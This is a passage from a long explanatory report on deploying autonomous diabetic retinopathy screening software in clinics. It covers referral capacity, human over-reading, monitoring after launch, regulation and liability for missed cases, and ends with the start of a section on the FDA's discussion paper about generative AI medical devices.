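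One named person should be responsible for the list of referred patients and follow up with those who miss appointments. The ACCESS coordinator collected three phone numbers from every participant, but the researchers still lost touch with three people in the referral group. An entry should stay open until the patient has attended or clearly declined, even if someone has left a voicemail. The person responsible for the list also needs access to the eye clinic's attendance records, or a contact there who will send them, because a referral letter in the patient's file doesn't show whether the patient was seen.

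The clinic and the eye service then have to agree on referral numbers. Suppose a practice screens 1,000 people a year, 5% of whom have referable disease. If IDx-DR matched its trial accuracy and gave results for 90% of patients, it would flag about 119 people and give no result for 100. The practice would refer both groups, making about 219 referrals a year, or just over four a week. Roughly 44 of those patients would have the disease.

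If half of the 219 referred patients attend, the eye clinic needs about 110 appointments a year. If better booking and chasing raise attendance to 80%, it needs 175. Poor attendance can therefore hide a shortage of appointments, which may appear once attendance improves. The clinic should plan for nearly all 219 patients, plus repeat visits for those who turn out to need treatment. At 50% attendance, about two patients a week would need chasing after missing a first appointment, which a nurse or receptionist can manage if it is part of the job.

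If the eye clinic has fewer places than that, the practice can reduce the expected demand before launch by adding dilating drops and a human reader for flagged pictures. The reader can also move the worst cases to the front of the queue. Another option is to screen fewer patients at first, starting with those who have gone longest without an examination.

In *Using AI to Advance Equity in Eye Care*, Steinzor and Armstrong (2026) list strong referral partnerships among the factors that will decide whether screening reaches the people most likely to lose their sight. They also warn that overwhelmed, understaffed clinics often lack time even to take the pictures. Such a clinic should find the staff hours for booking appointments and following up with patients before it buys a camera. If no eye service within reach will accept its patients, the clinic should not start screening until one does.

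## Human checks and monitoring after launch

After launch, a clinic can catch a system's errors by having people read some of the same images and by watching its monthly figures for changes. It can't assume that earlier research has found the problems. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found studies of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission for just 0.2% of FDA-cleared AI devices.

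### How much a person reads

Over-reading means a human expert reads images the software has already read. A clinic can over-read every image, some or none. First-year figures from Stanford's IDx-DR screening programme show how much work each choice involves. Of 1,222 visits, about 147 produced a positive result, 629 produced a negative result and 446 produced no result.

| Form of check | Visits a person would read | Corrects false alarms | Finds missed disease |
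|---|---|---|---|
| Every visit | 1,222 | Yes | Yes |
| Positive results and refusals | 593 | Yes | No |
| Positive results only | 147 | Yes | No |
| One in ten negative results | 63 | No | About one case in ten |
| None | 0 | No | No |

*"Missed disease" means disease in patients whom the software cleared.*

Having a human read every case takes as much work as having no software, and the benefit depends on how the clinic resolves disagreements between the two. If the reader can overrule the software's positive results, the clinic still misses any disease the reader misses. In the Thai national study, the specialist over-readers missed more disease than the software did. If the clinic instead refers everyone whom either the reader or the software flags, it misses fewer people but gets the false alarms of both.

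Having a person review only the positive results adds little work and spares many healthy people an appointment. But it lowers sensitivity whenever the reviewer wrongly rejects a true positive.

Sampling the negative results measures how often the software misses disease, so that the clinic can act if the rate is too high. It does not protect patients outside the sample.

If no human re-reads the images, a patient whose disease the system misses depends on next year's test to catch it. The US systems normally work this way, which is reasonable only if someone has already measured the miss rate on similar patients.

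Software can also take over most of the photograph grading that doctors already do. Ansari and colleagues describe a Spanish before-and-after study of more than 42,000 patients, in which family doctors found more disease when a program called NaIA-RD helped them grade photographs. When the program worked alone, it cut clinicians' workload to less than a quarter and missed no sight-threatening cases.

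### Stanford's two and a half years

Stanford is a useful test because it changed who read the photographs and little else. For 18 months, retina specialists read photographs from 790 visits to seven primary care and endocrinology clinics. IDx-DR then took over for 12 months, with the same model of camera and largely the same staff. Dow and colleagues report that the specialists found more-than-mild retinopathy in 5.6% of the visits they could grade, while the software flagged 19.0%. The increase began in the software's first month of use.

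A jump like that could mean that the specialists had been missing disease or that the software was raising false alarms. To find out, the researchers compared both with examinations by a retina specialist. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Ill patients flagged | Healthy patients cleared |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 35 of 58 (60.3%) |
| Specialists reading photographs | 16 of 23 (69.5%) | 96 of 99 (96.9%) |

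The software was probably less sensitive and more specific than these figures suggest. Most of the examined patients had come because the software flagged them or refused to grade their pictures, so cleared patients were under-represented. A rough correction is to apply the disease rates found in the examined patients to everyone with a software result. About 48% of the examined positives had the disease, which would mean about 70 true positives and 77 false alarms among all 147 positives. One of the 36 examined negatives had it, which would mean about 17 missed cases among all 629 negatives. Specificity then rises to about 89%, close to the pivotal trial's figure, and sensitivity falls to about 80%. The sensitivity estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single missed case.

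Both explanations for the jump are probably right. About half of the software's positives were false alarms, and the true positives came to about 9% of graded visits, more than the specialists had flagged in total.

#### Adding a reader for the positives

Dow and colleagues then simulated a hybrid workflow in which an experienced retina specialist reviewed every positive result before referral. False alarms among the examined patients fell from 23 to one, and the share of patients with positive results who had the disease rose from 47.7% to 95.5%. The reported sensitivity stayed at 95.5%, which would mean the specialist rejected none of the 21 true positives.

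Other figures in the same paper make that unlikely. In five patients, the software and the examination both found disease that the specialists' consensus on the photographs missed. The experienced reader differed from the consensus in only two of 80 cases, so must have rejected at least three of those five true positives. That would put the hybrid's sensitivity at 82% or lower. The reduction in false alarms is convincing, but a clinic should expect the hybrid to miss some true cases that the software alone would catch.

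#### What the extra week may cost

Human review also takes time. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* (2023) compares three workflows in the Stanford programme, which had screened 2,243 adults. Patients got results within 48 hours when the software worked alone, and within seven days when a person read the photographs or checked the software's results.

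| Workflow | Time to result | Attended the university eye institute |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Up to 48 hours | 99 of 279 (35.5%) |
| Software, then human reader | Up to 7 days | 12 of 103 (11.7%) |
| Human reader alone | Up to 7 days | 14 of 117 (12.0%) |

If these attendance rates held for people with disease, the delay would matter far more than the reader's accuracy. Of 100 people with disease, the software might flag 95, and 34 of those would attend. At the hybrid workflow's attendance rate, only 11 would attend, even if the reader rejected no true positives.

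But the comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The programme began in September 2019, so its 18 months of human reading included the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. The groups also seem to differ in why they were referred. At the specialists' 5.1% positive rate across all visits, 117 positives would require about 2,300 visits, more than the number of patients in the whole study. So many of the 117 probably had unreadable pictures, which give people less reason to attend than a finding of disease. The table also leaves out visits to other eye doctors. Including those, 69.2% of patients the software flagged saw an ophthalmologist within 90 days.

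A clinic can have both speed and a human check by booking the follow-up appointment at once and cancelling it if the human reader finds no disease. The patient leaves with a date, and the reader has until then to finish.

In *Targeted Interventions Lead to Quality Improvement in Year 2*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) write that a larger share of patients got a result in the programme's second year, after staff had further training and regular reports on camera use. Visits rose by 21.9%, though the programme had also added sites.

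### The dispute over physician review

In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the main US doctors' organisation, debated whether AI should be allowed to make diagnoses without a physician. The proposal began with the Texas Medical Association, according to Pierce, in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. The committee that reviewed it recommended lobbying for a ban on AI as "an independent diagnostic or prescriptive tool". Delegates adopted a softer text, which AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026) gives in a preliminary record. The AMA will now seek laws requiring that autonomous tools:

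- work within a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician"
- respect continuity of care
- have auditable evidence of safety and efficacy
- come under suitable regulation, including on liability
- follow the AMA's existing AI policy

*AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026) reports delegates' objections to AI replacing physicians. Avani Patel, a Mississippi physician, described a program that mistook a patient's haemoglobin level for a blood sugar measure and diagnosed diabetes. Leanna Knight, a delegate from Rhode Island, feared that poorer communities would get "algorithmic care instead of direct physician evaluation". Philip Bernard, who chairs the Texas association's committee on AI, said that removing the physician would damage the relationship with the patient. The American Academy of Family Physicians wanted more study before any vote,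 but it too supports AI only where physicians can verify the output.

Developers of autonomous screening reply that requiring expert review would defeat its purpose. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that responsible use in primary care requires removing the need for that review. They write that the share of people with diabetes who have the recommended eye examinations had not risen in 15 years, despite large efforts to raise it. If an expert must read every image, the number of experts limits how many people a programme can screen.

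Other critics say mandatory review may also make care worse. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) describes an opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA* co-written by Zeke Emanuel, a former White House health adviser. Emanuel and his co-authors argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at several cognitive tasks, and that keeping humans in the loop may lead to worse outcomes. The piece is about generative AI, so it is only indirect evidence on retinal screening. Dow and colleagues do cite studies in which people working with AI did worse than either did alone.

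The two sides are closer on retinopathy than they sound. The adopted text does not require a physician to read each image. A family doctor who orders the test, sees the result and makes the referral could reasonably claim to be directing its use, and under the LumineticsCore label, physicians already review the result. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Owens that he does not consider simply performing a diagnostic test to be the practice of medicine. An earlier AMA feature, *This ophthalmologist is doing health care AI the right way*, praised the founder of IDx for testing the system in primary care offices. However, the AMA's press release on the June policies describes AI as an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker", which is hard to reconcile with a system that clears patients on its own.

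The value of a physician's review depends on which errors that physician can recognize. A family doctor can notice that a result doesn't fit the patient, as in the haemoglobin case. In retinal screening, they could notice a negative result for someone with new floaters, or a report filed under the wrong name. Few family doctors can find a small bleed in a photograph, so having them sign every result would improve accuracy little, though it might affect who is liable for a missed case. An eye specialist can find the bleed, but these clinics don't have one.

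Knight's concern is most serious where software would replace an eye service that patients already use. Where most patients get no eye examination, requiring specialist review could mean they still get none. Retinal screening therefore needs a doctor to check that each result fits the patient, and eye specialists to review a sample of cases large enough to measure the software's errors.

### What can change after launch

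A common problem is that the patients or images a device receives gradually become different from those in its tests, which the FDA calls data drift. Akin's *FDA Continues Focus On AI Fronts, Seeks Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in patient demographics, data inputs and clinical practice among the causes. In a screening clinic, the camera, staff, patients and software are the most likely to change.

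A replacement camera may produce images with different colours or sharpness, and the old one can collect dust on its lens. A trained operator may leave and pass on only part of what they knew. At the hospital in Karlsburg, Germany, the student's pictures got worse after a break of several months. Staff may also start using dilating drops, which changes the refusal rate and the mix of patients who get a result.

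The patients change partly because screening finds those who are ill. US labels mostly exclude people with diagnosed retinopathy, so each round of screening removes many patients with the disease from the next. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have the disease in the first year and 5% in the second. At IDx-DR's trial accuracy, the share of positive results that are correct falls from 51% to 33%. The eye clinic will notice more false alarms and may blame the software, even though it has not changed.

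A new software version can change results. Before it goes live, the clinic or the maker should test it on a fixed set of the clinic's own stored photographs, including some from patients with confirmed disease. An eye specialist should review every patient whose result changed. The test will reveal a shifted threshold or a stricter quality check, but not problems with new photographs. The contract should require the maker to give notice of each update and allow time for the test.

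### What the monthly figures can show

Refusals are the easiest problem to detect because they are common. A clinic that screens 400 people a month with a 10% refusal rate can expect about 40 refusals, and chance alone will usually keep the number between 28 and 52. If the rate rises to 15%, the clinic will see about 60, which stands out within a month. A clinic that screens 40 people a month would see six refusals instead of four, a difference that could easily be chance, so it should look at its figures by quarter.

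Tracking the share of patients flagged works well for detecting false positives but poorly for detecting missed disease. At IDx-DR's trial accuracy and a 5% disease rate, the software flags about 132 people in every 1,000, and 88 of them are healthy. If sensitivity fell by half, it would still flag about 110. Few clinics would notice the difference, though the software would be missing more than half of the patients with the disease.

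To detect missed disease, someone has to check patients the software cleared. Small samples are unreliable here too. In the same example, about one cleared patient in 135 has the disease. A reader who checks 50 cleared patients a month will find no misses in about seven months out of ten. If the software starts missing twice as many, the reader will still find none in nearly half of the months. Over a full year, the reader would find about four misses at the original rate and nine at the doubled rate, and random variation can make even that difference hard to detect.

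#### How many cases a clinic needs

Finding no misses is reassuring only if the sample included enough people with the disease. If the software's true miss rate is *m*, the chance that it flags all of *n* ill patients is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *m* gives the largest miss rate that still fits the result:

Upper 95% bound on the miss rate ≈ 3 / *n*

If a system misses none of 30 ill patients, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, and that upper limit falls to about 3% if it misses none of 100.

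Severe disease is rare, so readers must grade many patients to find 100 cases. Based on figures from Google's Indian programme, about 3.7% of the people it screened had severe or proliferative disease. At that rate, a random sample needs about 2,700 patients to include 100 severe cases (100 ÷ 0.037). At three minutes per patient, grading them would take 135 hours.

If a clinic's software finds 45 of 50 cases, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 78% to 97%.

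Small clinics have to pool their data to measure sensitivity precisely. If ten clinics each detected 45 of 50 cases, together they would have detected 450 of 500, with a confidence interval of about 87% to 92%. The clinics all need to use the same software version. They should also check each site separately, because the pooled sensitivity would still be 90% if nine clinics had a sensitivity of 92% and the tenth had 72%.

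Clinics can also look back for cases the software missed. When an eye specialist finds advanced disease in someone the software cleared in the past year or so, staff should have a specialist read the old photographs. This costs little and focuses on the misses that did the most harm. It can't provide a miss rate, because it leaves out patients who never see an eye specialist.

### What to log and when to stop

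The limits below are starting points, which each clinic should adjust to its own numbers before launch.

| Record each month | Investigate if | Stop automatic results if |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, by operator and camera | The count is outside its usual range | The eye clinic cannot see the patients refused |
| Share of patients flagged | It jumps or drops after any change | Nobody can explain a large jump or drop |
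| Share of flagged patients with confirmed disease | It falls by a third over a quarter | A test on stored photographs shows that the software has changed |
| Disease found in sampled negatives | There is any miss | The miss is proliferative disease in a readable picture |
| Referred patients seen, and their wait | Attendance falls or waits lengthen | No appointments are available |
| Software version, camera and staff | Anything changes | A new version or camera goes live untested |

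A result filed under the wrong patient's name should also stop the system at once, because other results may be misfiled too. One missed case of proliferative disease is reason enough to pause the system. A single miss doesn't prove that the software has got worse, but IDx-DR flagged all 16 such cases in its pivotal trial, and another miss could cause permanent harm. If reviewers trace the miss to a small lesion at the edge of one picture, the clinic can restart the system within days.

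If the clinic has arranged it in advance, staff can continue screening after the software is stopped by sending photographs to human readers. The clinic also has to decide how far back to recheck results. If a faulty version went live on 1 March and someone noticed the fault on 20 April, a human reader should check the photographs of everyone it cleared in those seven weeks. The clinic therefore has to keep the photographs and a record of which version analyzed them.

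Someone also needs the authority to switch the system off. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a US patient-safety nonprofit, wants buyers to decide who may shut a device down and how anyone would notice it failing. In a small practice, a named doctor or nurse should have this authority and be able to use it the same day without asking the manufacturer.

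### What regulators require of makers

US makers must report to the FDA, normally within 30 days, any death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. The FDA can order further studies of some devices, but no general US rule makes the maker of a screening system keep measuring its accuracy in clinics.

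European rules require more active monitoring. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, makers must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on each device throughout its life. They must report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days, and write periodic safety reports on all but the lowest-risk devices. Great Britain introduced similar duties on 16 June 2025, including the same 15-day limit for most cases. Neither set of rules sets how many cleared patients' results a person must re-read.

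Incident reports are a poor way to learn about missed retinopathy, and the clinic's own sample is more useful. The patient feels well, the clinic believes the negative result, and a specialist who finds advanced disease two years later may not know that software had screened the patient as negative. If nobody links the miss to the device, its maker cannot report it.

On 30 September 2025, the FDA acknowledged a gap in its methods and asked for public comment by 1 December on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. According to Akin, the agency noted that makers test many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how they will perform in practice. It asked about performance measures, evaluation methods, data sources, triggers for a response, how people use the devices, and other good practices.

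In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices that again asked for views on monitoring after sale. In November, ECRI announced that it would work with the agency and was looking for US hospitals to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices in use, according to Health Data Management. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, writes that more than 1,600 AI devices have been authorised and that regulators have no central way to track their performance after deployment. The discussion paper and the ECRI project may lead to such a system, but neither gives makers any new duty.

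## Who pays when the system is wrong

If an autonomous system clears someone who later loses their sight to retinopathy, that person could seek compensation from the doctor, the clinic or the software's maker. Liability law developed around a clinician who reads the image, but an autonomous system gives its result without a clinician reading it.

### How liability falls by default

When an eye specialist misreads a photograph, the patient has to show that a reasonably careful specialist would have seen the disease and that the delay caused harm. According to *Current status and practical considerations of artificial intelligence use in screening*, a consensus paper by retinal experts, physicians are usually liable for their own negligence, healthcare organisations for their staff's errors, and makers for faulty products or for failing to disclose a product's limits.

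When software advises a clinician, the clinician is the most exposed to liability. Most legal experts hold the professional responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026). *Behind the mask*, a 2023 review of AI in ophthalmology, reports that US courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to the developers of healthcare algorithms. Contracts can also protect developers. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

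That defence is weaker for a retinopathy system that works alone. A family doctor still reviews the result, but few family doctors could tell from the photograph that it was wrong. A doctor who did everything a careful family doctor would do may not have been negligent.

Saenz, Harned and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*, think doctors are fairly safe from liability. They cite legal scholars who sorted a doctor's use of such a system into eight scenarios and found a risk in only two. In the first, the doctor rejects correct advice that matches standard care. In the second, the doctor follows wrong advice that departs from standard care, although simulated jurors often cleared the doctor even then. A family doctor who follows a false negative probably fits neither scenario, because standard care for someone with no detected disease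 is a repeat test in a year. A doctor who dismisses a correct positive result fits the first.

Michael Abràmoff, a co-author of the paper, founded the company that makes IDx-DR and has an interest in reassuring doctors. The paper concedes that only court decisions will settle the matter. Hanhart and colleagues are less confident and describe clinicians as possible "liability sinks", people held responsible for AI decisions they have little control over.

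Suing the maker can be hard even when the doctor is protected from liability. According to Medical Brief, Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, who co-wrote a report on the subject, warns that patients may struggle to get information about how a product works, propose a better design or prove that the software caused the harm. The doctor, hospital and maker may also blame one another, and their contracts may have shifted liability among them.

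### What the maker of IDx-DR has promised

Hanhart and colleagues report that Digital Diagnostics accepts contractual liability for diagnostic errors, an arrangement they call exceptional. *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Training in Medical Education*, a 2019 paper, mentions that a recently launched autonomous retinopathy system, evidently the company's IDx-DR, had malpractice and liability insurance.

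Digital Diagnostics' public statements are more general. In *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations*, the company welcomes the view that autonomous systems "are distinguished by the responsibility to manage issues of liability". In a later release, *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations, and costs* (2023), Abràmoff describes liability as "a means of facilitating increased access" to good technology. These statements endorse the principle that makers should pay, but a clinic can enforce only what its own contract contains.

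That contract appears to cover wrong disease results when the clinic has used the system as labelled, but it may have limits. Saenz and colleagues write that makers can negotiate a cap on what they owe a hospital, or an indemnity, under which the hospital covers the maker's losses when hospital staff caused the harm. They are describing makers in general, but a buyer should check any contract for both terms.

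An insurance cap matters more for software than for a doctor, because the same fault can reach every clinic at once. Suppose 1,000 clinics each screen 20 people a month and 5% of those people have referable disease. At IDx-DR's trial sensitivity, the software would miss about 128 people with the disease each month. A faulty update that doubled the miss rate would add another 128 every month until someone noticed. Insurance that would easily cover one doctor's mistakes might not cover that many missed cases.

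The clinic or its payers also fund the liability protection in advance. In *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues (2022) count this protection among the costs that a maker recovers through its charge per patient, along with research, operating costs and updates. Medicare's fee formula already includes a similar component for doctors' professional liability insurance.

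No lawsuit over a missed case appears to have tested the promise. The lack of such a lawsuit is weak evidence of how often the software is wrong, because few people have had the test, a patient with a false negative may never learn of the error, and a company can settle a claim privately.

### What doctors and hospitals want

The AMA has long wanted makers of autonomous systems to pay for the systems' errors. Its 2024 report *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* quotes a policy under which liability should fall on whoever best knows a system's risks and can best prevent the harm. The policy says developers of autonomous screening, diagnosis and treatment systems "must accept this liability" for system failure or misdiagnosis, carry insurance and put the obligation into agreements with users. Abràmoff and colleagues write that the policy "requires" makers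 to assume liability, but a professional association cannot bind a company the way a court, a legislature or a signed contract can.

The AMA's issue brief of autumn 2026 extends the argument to all clinical AI. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the brief assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they don't control much of how others build and deploy it. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the brief also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. Such clauses can require the clinic that bought a product to cover its maker's losses.

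In the second week of November, the AMA called for federal and state laws to put this into practice. Bettelheim lists three demands:

- Physicians should be protected from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended.
- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.
- Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors should be responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular product.

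The AMA represents doctors, so it naturally wants someone else to pay. The insurance requirement would also help patients. Without it, protecting doctors from liability could leave an injured patient with only a small company to sue, and that company might have no money to pay.

The shield would not cover every use, either. In its 2024 report, the AMA accepts that physicians are ultimately responsible for selecting and using devices appropriately. A family doctor who uses a retinopathy system to screen someone with new floaters, for example, is not using it as intended. The AMA also warns that pleading ignorance of how a system works would probably weaken a doctor's defence.

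In October 2026, provider groups argued to the FDA that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Hospitals generally want makers to do the monitoring too, according to Bettelheim, because flaws in opaque systems are hard for them to find. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach and avoid imposing monitoring duties that ignore a product's risk.

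These comments concern generative AI, so they apply only indirectly to retinal screening. The FDA doesn't decide who compensates a patient. It can impose duties on makers, and a breach may help a patient prove fault, but the claim usually depends on state law and the contract.

### The European Union's new rules

European law gives an injured patient a more direct claim against the maker. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a clinic's computer or over the internet. Lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product under the 1985 directive it replaces.

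The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products generally stay under the old rules, so the new rules may not cover a system that a clinic installed in 2023 unless a later software change is substantial enough to make it a new product.

A patient who claims under the directive does not have to prove that the maker was careless. The patient must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Several provisions make this easier:

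- A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker fails to comply.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely.
- The maker stays liable for defects that arise from updates under its control, or from a failure to supply the updates needed for safety.
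- A maker cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person.

Patients normally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation usually ends ten years after the product reached the market, but the limit is 25 years when an injury is slow to appear. The longer limit could matter for retinopathy, which may take years to affect sight.

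Under the directive, a product is defective when it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so not every missed case is a defect. If the maker has disclosed that its software misses about one in eight people with referable disease, a single miss may be what a buyer should have expected. A pattern of misses after an update, or a sensitivity well below the stated figure, would be much stronger evidence of a defect. A contract that covers any diagnostic error could therefore protect a clinic against losses that the directive does not cover.

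*Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, a 2026 review, notes that EU law does not adjust liability to the level of autonomy declared in a device's CE marking, although the European Parliament recommended in 2017 that liability should take a system's autonomy into account. National negligence law still governs the clinic's own mistakes. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a proposal that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove.

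Each member state has to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, patients there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company and would have to sue under existing national law.

### Four ways to lose a patient

Some supporters of autonomous screening argue that a maker's liability keeps it safe, because a company that pays for errors will work to prevent them. This argument depends on which failures the company pays for. No court has ruled on the four cases below, so their likely outcomes are inferred from the labels, policies and contract terms already described.

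#### The software misreads a good image

A patient with no earlier diagnosis has clear photographs taken with the authorised camera, and the software reports no disease. A year later, a specialist finds advanced retinopathy and can see signs of it in the old photographs. Digital Diagnostics' promise appears to cover this case, which is also where the AMA most clearly wants the developer to pay.

The patient would still have to show that the delay caused harm. That is easier for someone who already had fragile new blood vessels than for someone with the mildest referable disease, which a specialist might only have monitored. The patient would also need the original photographs and a record of the software version, so a clinic that deletes them weakens its own case as well as the patient's.

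#### The clinic uses an unapproved camera

If a clinic's Topcon camera breaks, and a nurse uses another model that the authorisation does not cover, the software may accept the pictures and miss the disease. The clinic would then probably bear most of the liability. The 2020 paper *AI in Cardiac Imaging* reports that a Canadian radiologists' association thinks liability should shift towards the maker as autonomy increases, but only if the clinician can prove that the tool was used exactly as intended.

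The maker might still share the blame if it could easily have blocked pictures from other cameras. European courts judge a product's safety partly by its reasonably foreseeable use, and a maker can easily foresee that a clinic with a broken camera might use a different one.

#### Nobody follows up a refused patient

When the software cannot read a patient's pictures, it gives no disease result. If the clinic's staff then forget to book a specialist appointment, the maker would probably pay nothing, because the software worked as designed and its label required a retest or referral. Disease was common among patients with unreadable pictures in IDx-DR's pivotal trial, so missed appointments can leave quite a few ill people untreated.

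#### A referred patient never attends

If the software correctly flags the disease and the clinic sends a referral, but the patient never sees a specialist, the maker has no diagnostic error to pay for. The clinic may be liable if it failed to explain the result or to follow up on a missed appointment. If staff explained the danger clearly and called several times, the patient may have no claim against anyone.

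#### How many of these patients the promise covers

Of the 100 people with disease in the earlier estimates, only those whom the software wrongly cleared could have a claim for a diagnostic error, so the promise leaves out the rest.

| Programme | Never see a specialist | No result | Wrongly cleared | Flagged but did not attend | Share wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins, young people | 47 | 3 | 14 | 30 | 30% |
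| Rwanda, immediate result | 53 | 0 (assumed) | 8 | 45 | 15% |
| Karlsburg, refused patients sent home | 66 | 42 | 6 | 19 | 9% |

*Rows may not add up exactly because of rounding. Rwanda used different software, and Karlsburg's attendance rate is borrowed from Johns Hopkins.*

A maker that paid for every missed case would still not cover between 70% and 91% of the people who never reached a specialist. The clinic could have prevented most of those losses by taking better photographs, referring patients after refusals and following up missed appointments. If the maker had to pay for those losses too, the clinic would have less reason to do that work. The AMA's principle that liability should follow control therefore supports holding the maker liable for misreadings and the clinic liable for failures in its own process.

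Liability is also a weak deterrent when errors stay hidden. If only one missed case in 20 led to a successful claim, the maker would pay for 5% of its misses. Checking a sample of photographs from patients the system cleared would protect patients sooner and give the maker more reason to keep sensitivity high.

### What a maker gains by referring more

A maker that pays for missed disease but not for false alarms or refusals has a financial reason to make its system too cautious. In the earlier example of Google's software, lowering the threshold at a 5% disease rate added about 12 false alarms for each extra case found.

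For patients and the health service, that change is worthwhile if one missed case does more harm than about 12 unnecessary appointments. A maker that paid only for missed cases would gain either way, because the clinic and the patients would bear the cost of the appointments.

Refusals have a similar effect, because software that gives no result for a doubtful picture cannot wrongly clear the patient. How much the maker gains from this depends on how it charges. Suppose, with invented figures, that the maker earns $50 for each result and that a missed case costs it $2,000 on average, including misses that never lead to a claim. It would lose money on any patient with more than a 2.5% chance of being wrongly cleared ($50 ÷ $2,000), and would do better to refuse. If it also earned the fee for refusals, it would have a reason to refuse patients below that threshold too.

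Several things limit how far a maker can go in referring more patients to avoid missed cases. Clinics may not buy a system that sends half their patients to a specialist. A maker usually cannot change an authorised threshold without further regulatory work, and the US pivotal trials set minimum targets for specificity as well as sensitivity. Doctors face the same temptation to over-refer. A family doctor who feared a lawsuit over every false negative could refer all the patients the system cleared, and then the screening would save no appointments.

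#### Writing the missing costs into the contract

Buyers can also make the maker pay for excessive caution by limiting false alarms and refusals in the contract. At IDx-DR's trial accuracy, a clinic that screens 1,000 people with readable pictures, 5% of them with disease, should expect about 88 false alarms. With chance variation, the number would usually fall between about 70 and 106, so a contract could entitle the clinic to a refund if confirmed false alarms exceeded 110. The eye clinic would have to report what it found in each referred patient, and the limit would need adjusting if specialists had not yet seen some of the flagged patients.

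Refusals are harder to price because the maker can blame the clinic's photographs, often with good reason. Specialists could read most of the rejected pictures at Stanford but few of those at Karlsburg. A fair contract would have an independent reader check a sample of rejected pictures and charge the maker only for those that were good enough to grade. It should also require a check on accepted pictures, because otherwise the maker could avoid the charge by grading pictures that show too little of the retina.

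A hospital group may be able to negotiate such terms, but a practice that screens 500 people a year probably has little bargaining power. It could buy through a larger network, or at least ask for the right to end the contract if false alarms or refusals exceed an agreed rate.

#### Whether makers behave this way

There is little evidence that liability makes systems overcautious. At Karlsburg, IDx-DR left far more patients without a result than RetCAD did, and it often graded disease as more severe than the ophthalmologist did. Liability could explain both results, but there is also a good medical reason for a system designed to work without a human reader to reject poor images.

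Other comparisons don't fit the prediction. In the pivotal trials, IDx-DR had a higher specificity than EyeArt, even though the maker of IDx-DR is the one known for accepting liability. False-positive rates also varied widely among the eight systems tested in London, in a programme where human graders made the final decision. Makers therefore choose very different thresholds, and their reasons may have nothing to do with who pays.

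A convincing test would compare the same software's referral and refusal rates before and after its maker accepted liability, or between clinics with and without contractual limits. No published study appears to have made either comparison. A clinic that signs such a contract can collect some of this evidence by recording both rates from the first month and checking whether they rise after an update.

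## Extending autonomy to wider medical tasks

A retinal screener takes one kind of picture and returns one of a few fixed results. A system built on a language model can take whatever a patient types, ask follow-up questions, look up records and send a prescription to a pharmacy. The FDA is still working out how to regulate such systems, but Utah began testing one on patients in early 2026.

### The FDA's discussion paper

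The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released on 18 August 2026, covers devices that compose their output, such as text, instead of picking it from a fixed list. The agency states that this discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the ideas fall within its existing legal powers. The public had until 19 October to comment. Formal rules could be months or years away, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington. The key guidance took years to follow a similar FDA paper on AI devices in 2019.

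The FDA would judge the risk of each function by how independently it acts and how much harm could follow if someone relies on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information, directing someone towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. A chatbot that explains what a statin does would be low on both measures, while one that changed a heart patient's dose without anyone checking would be high on both.

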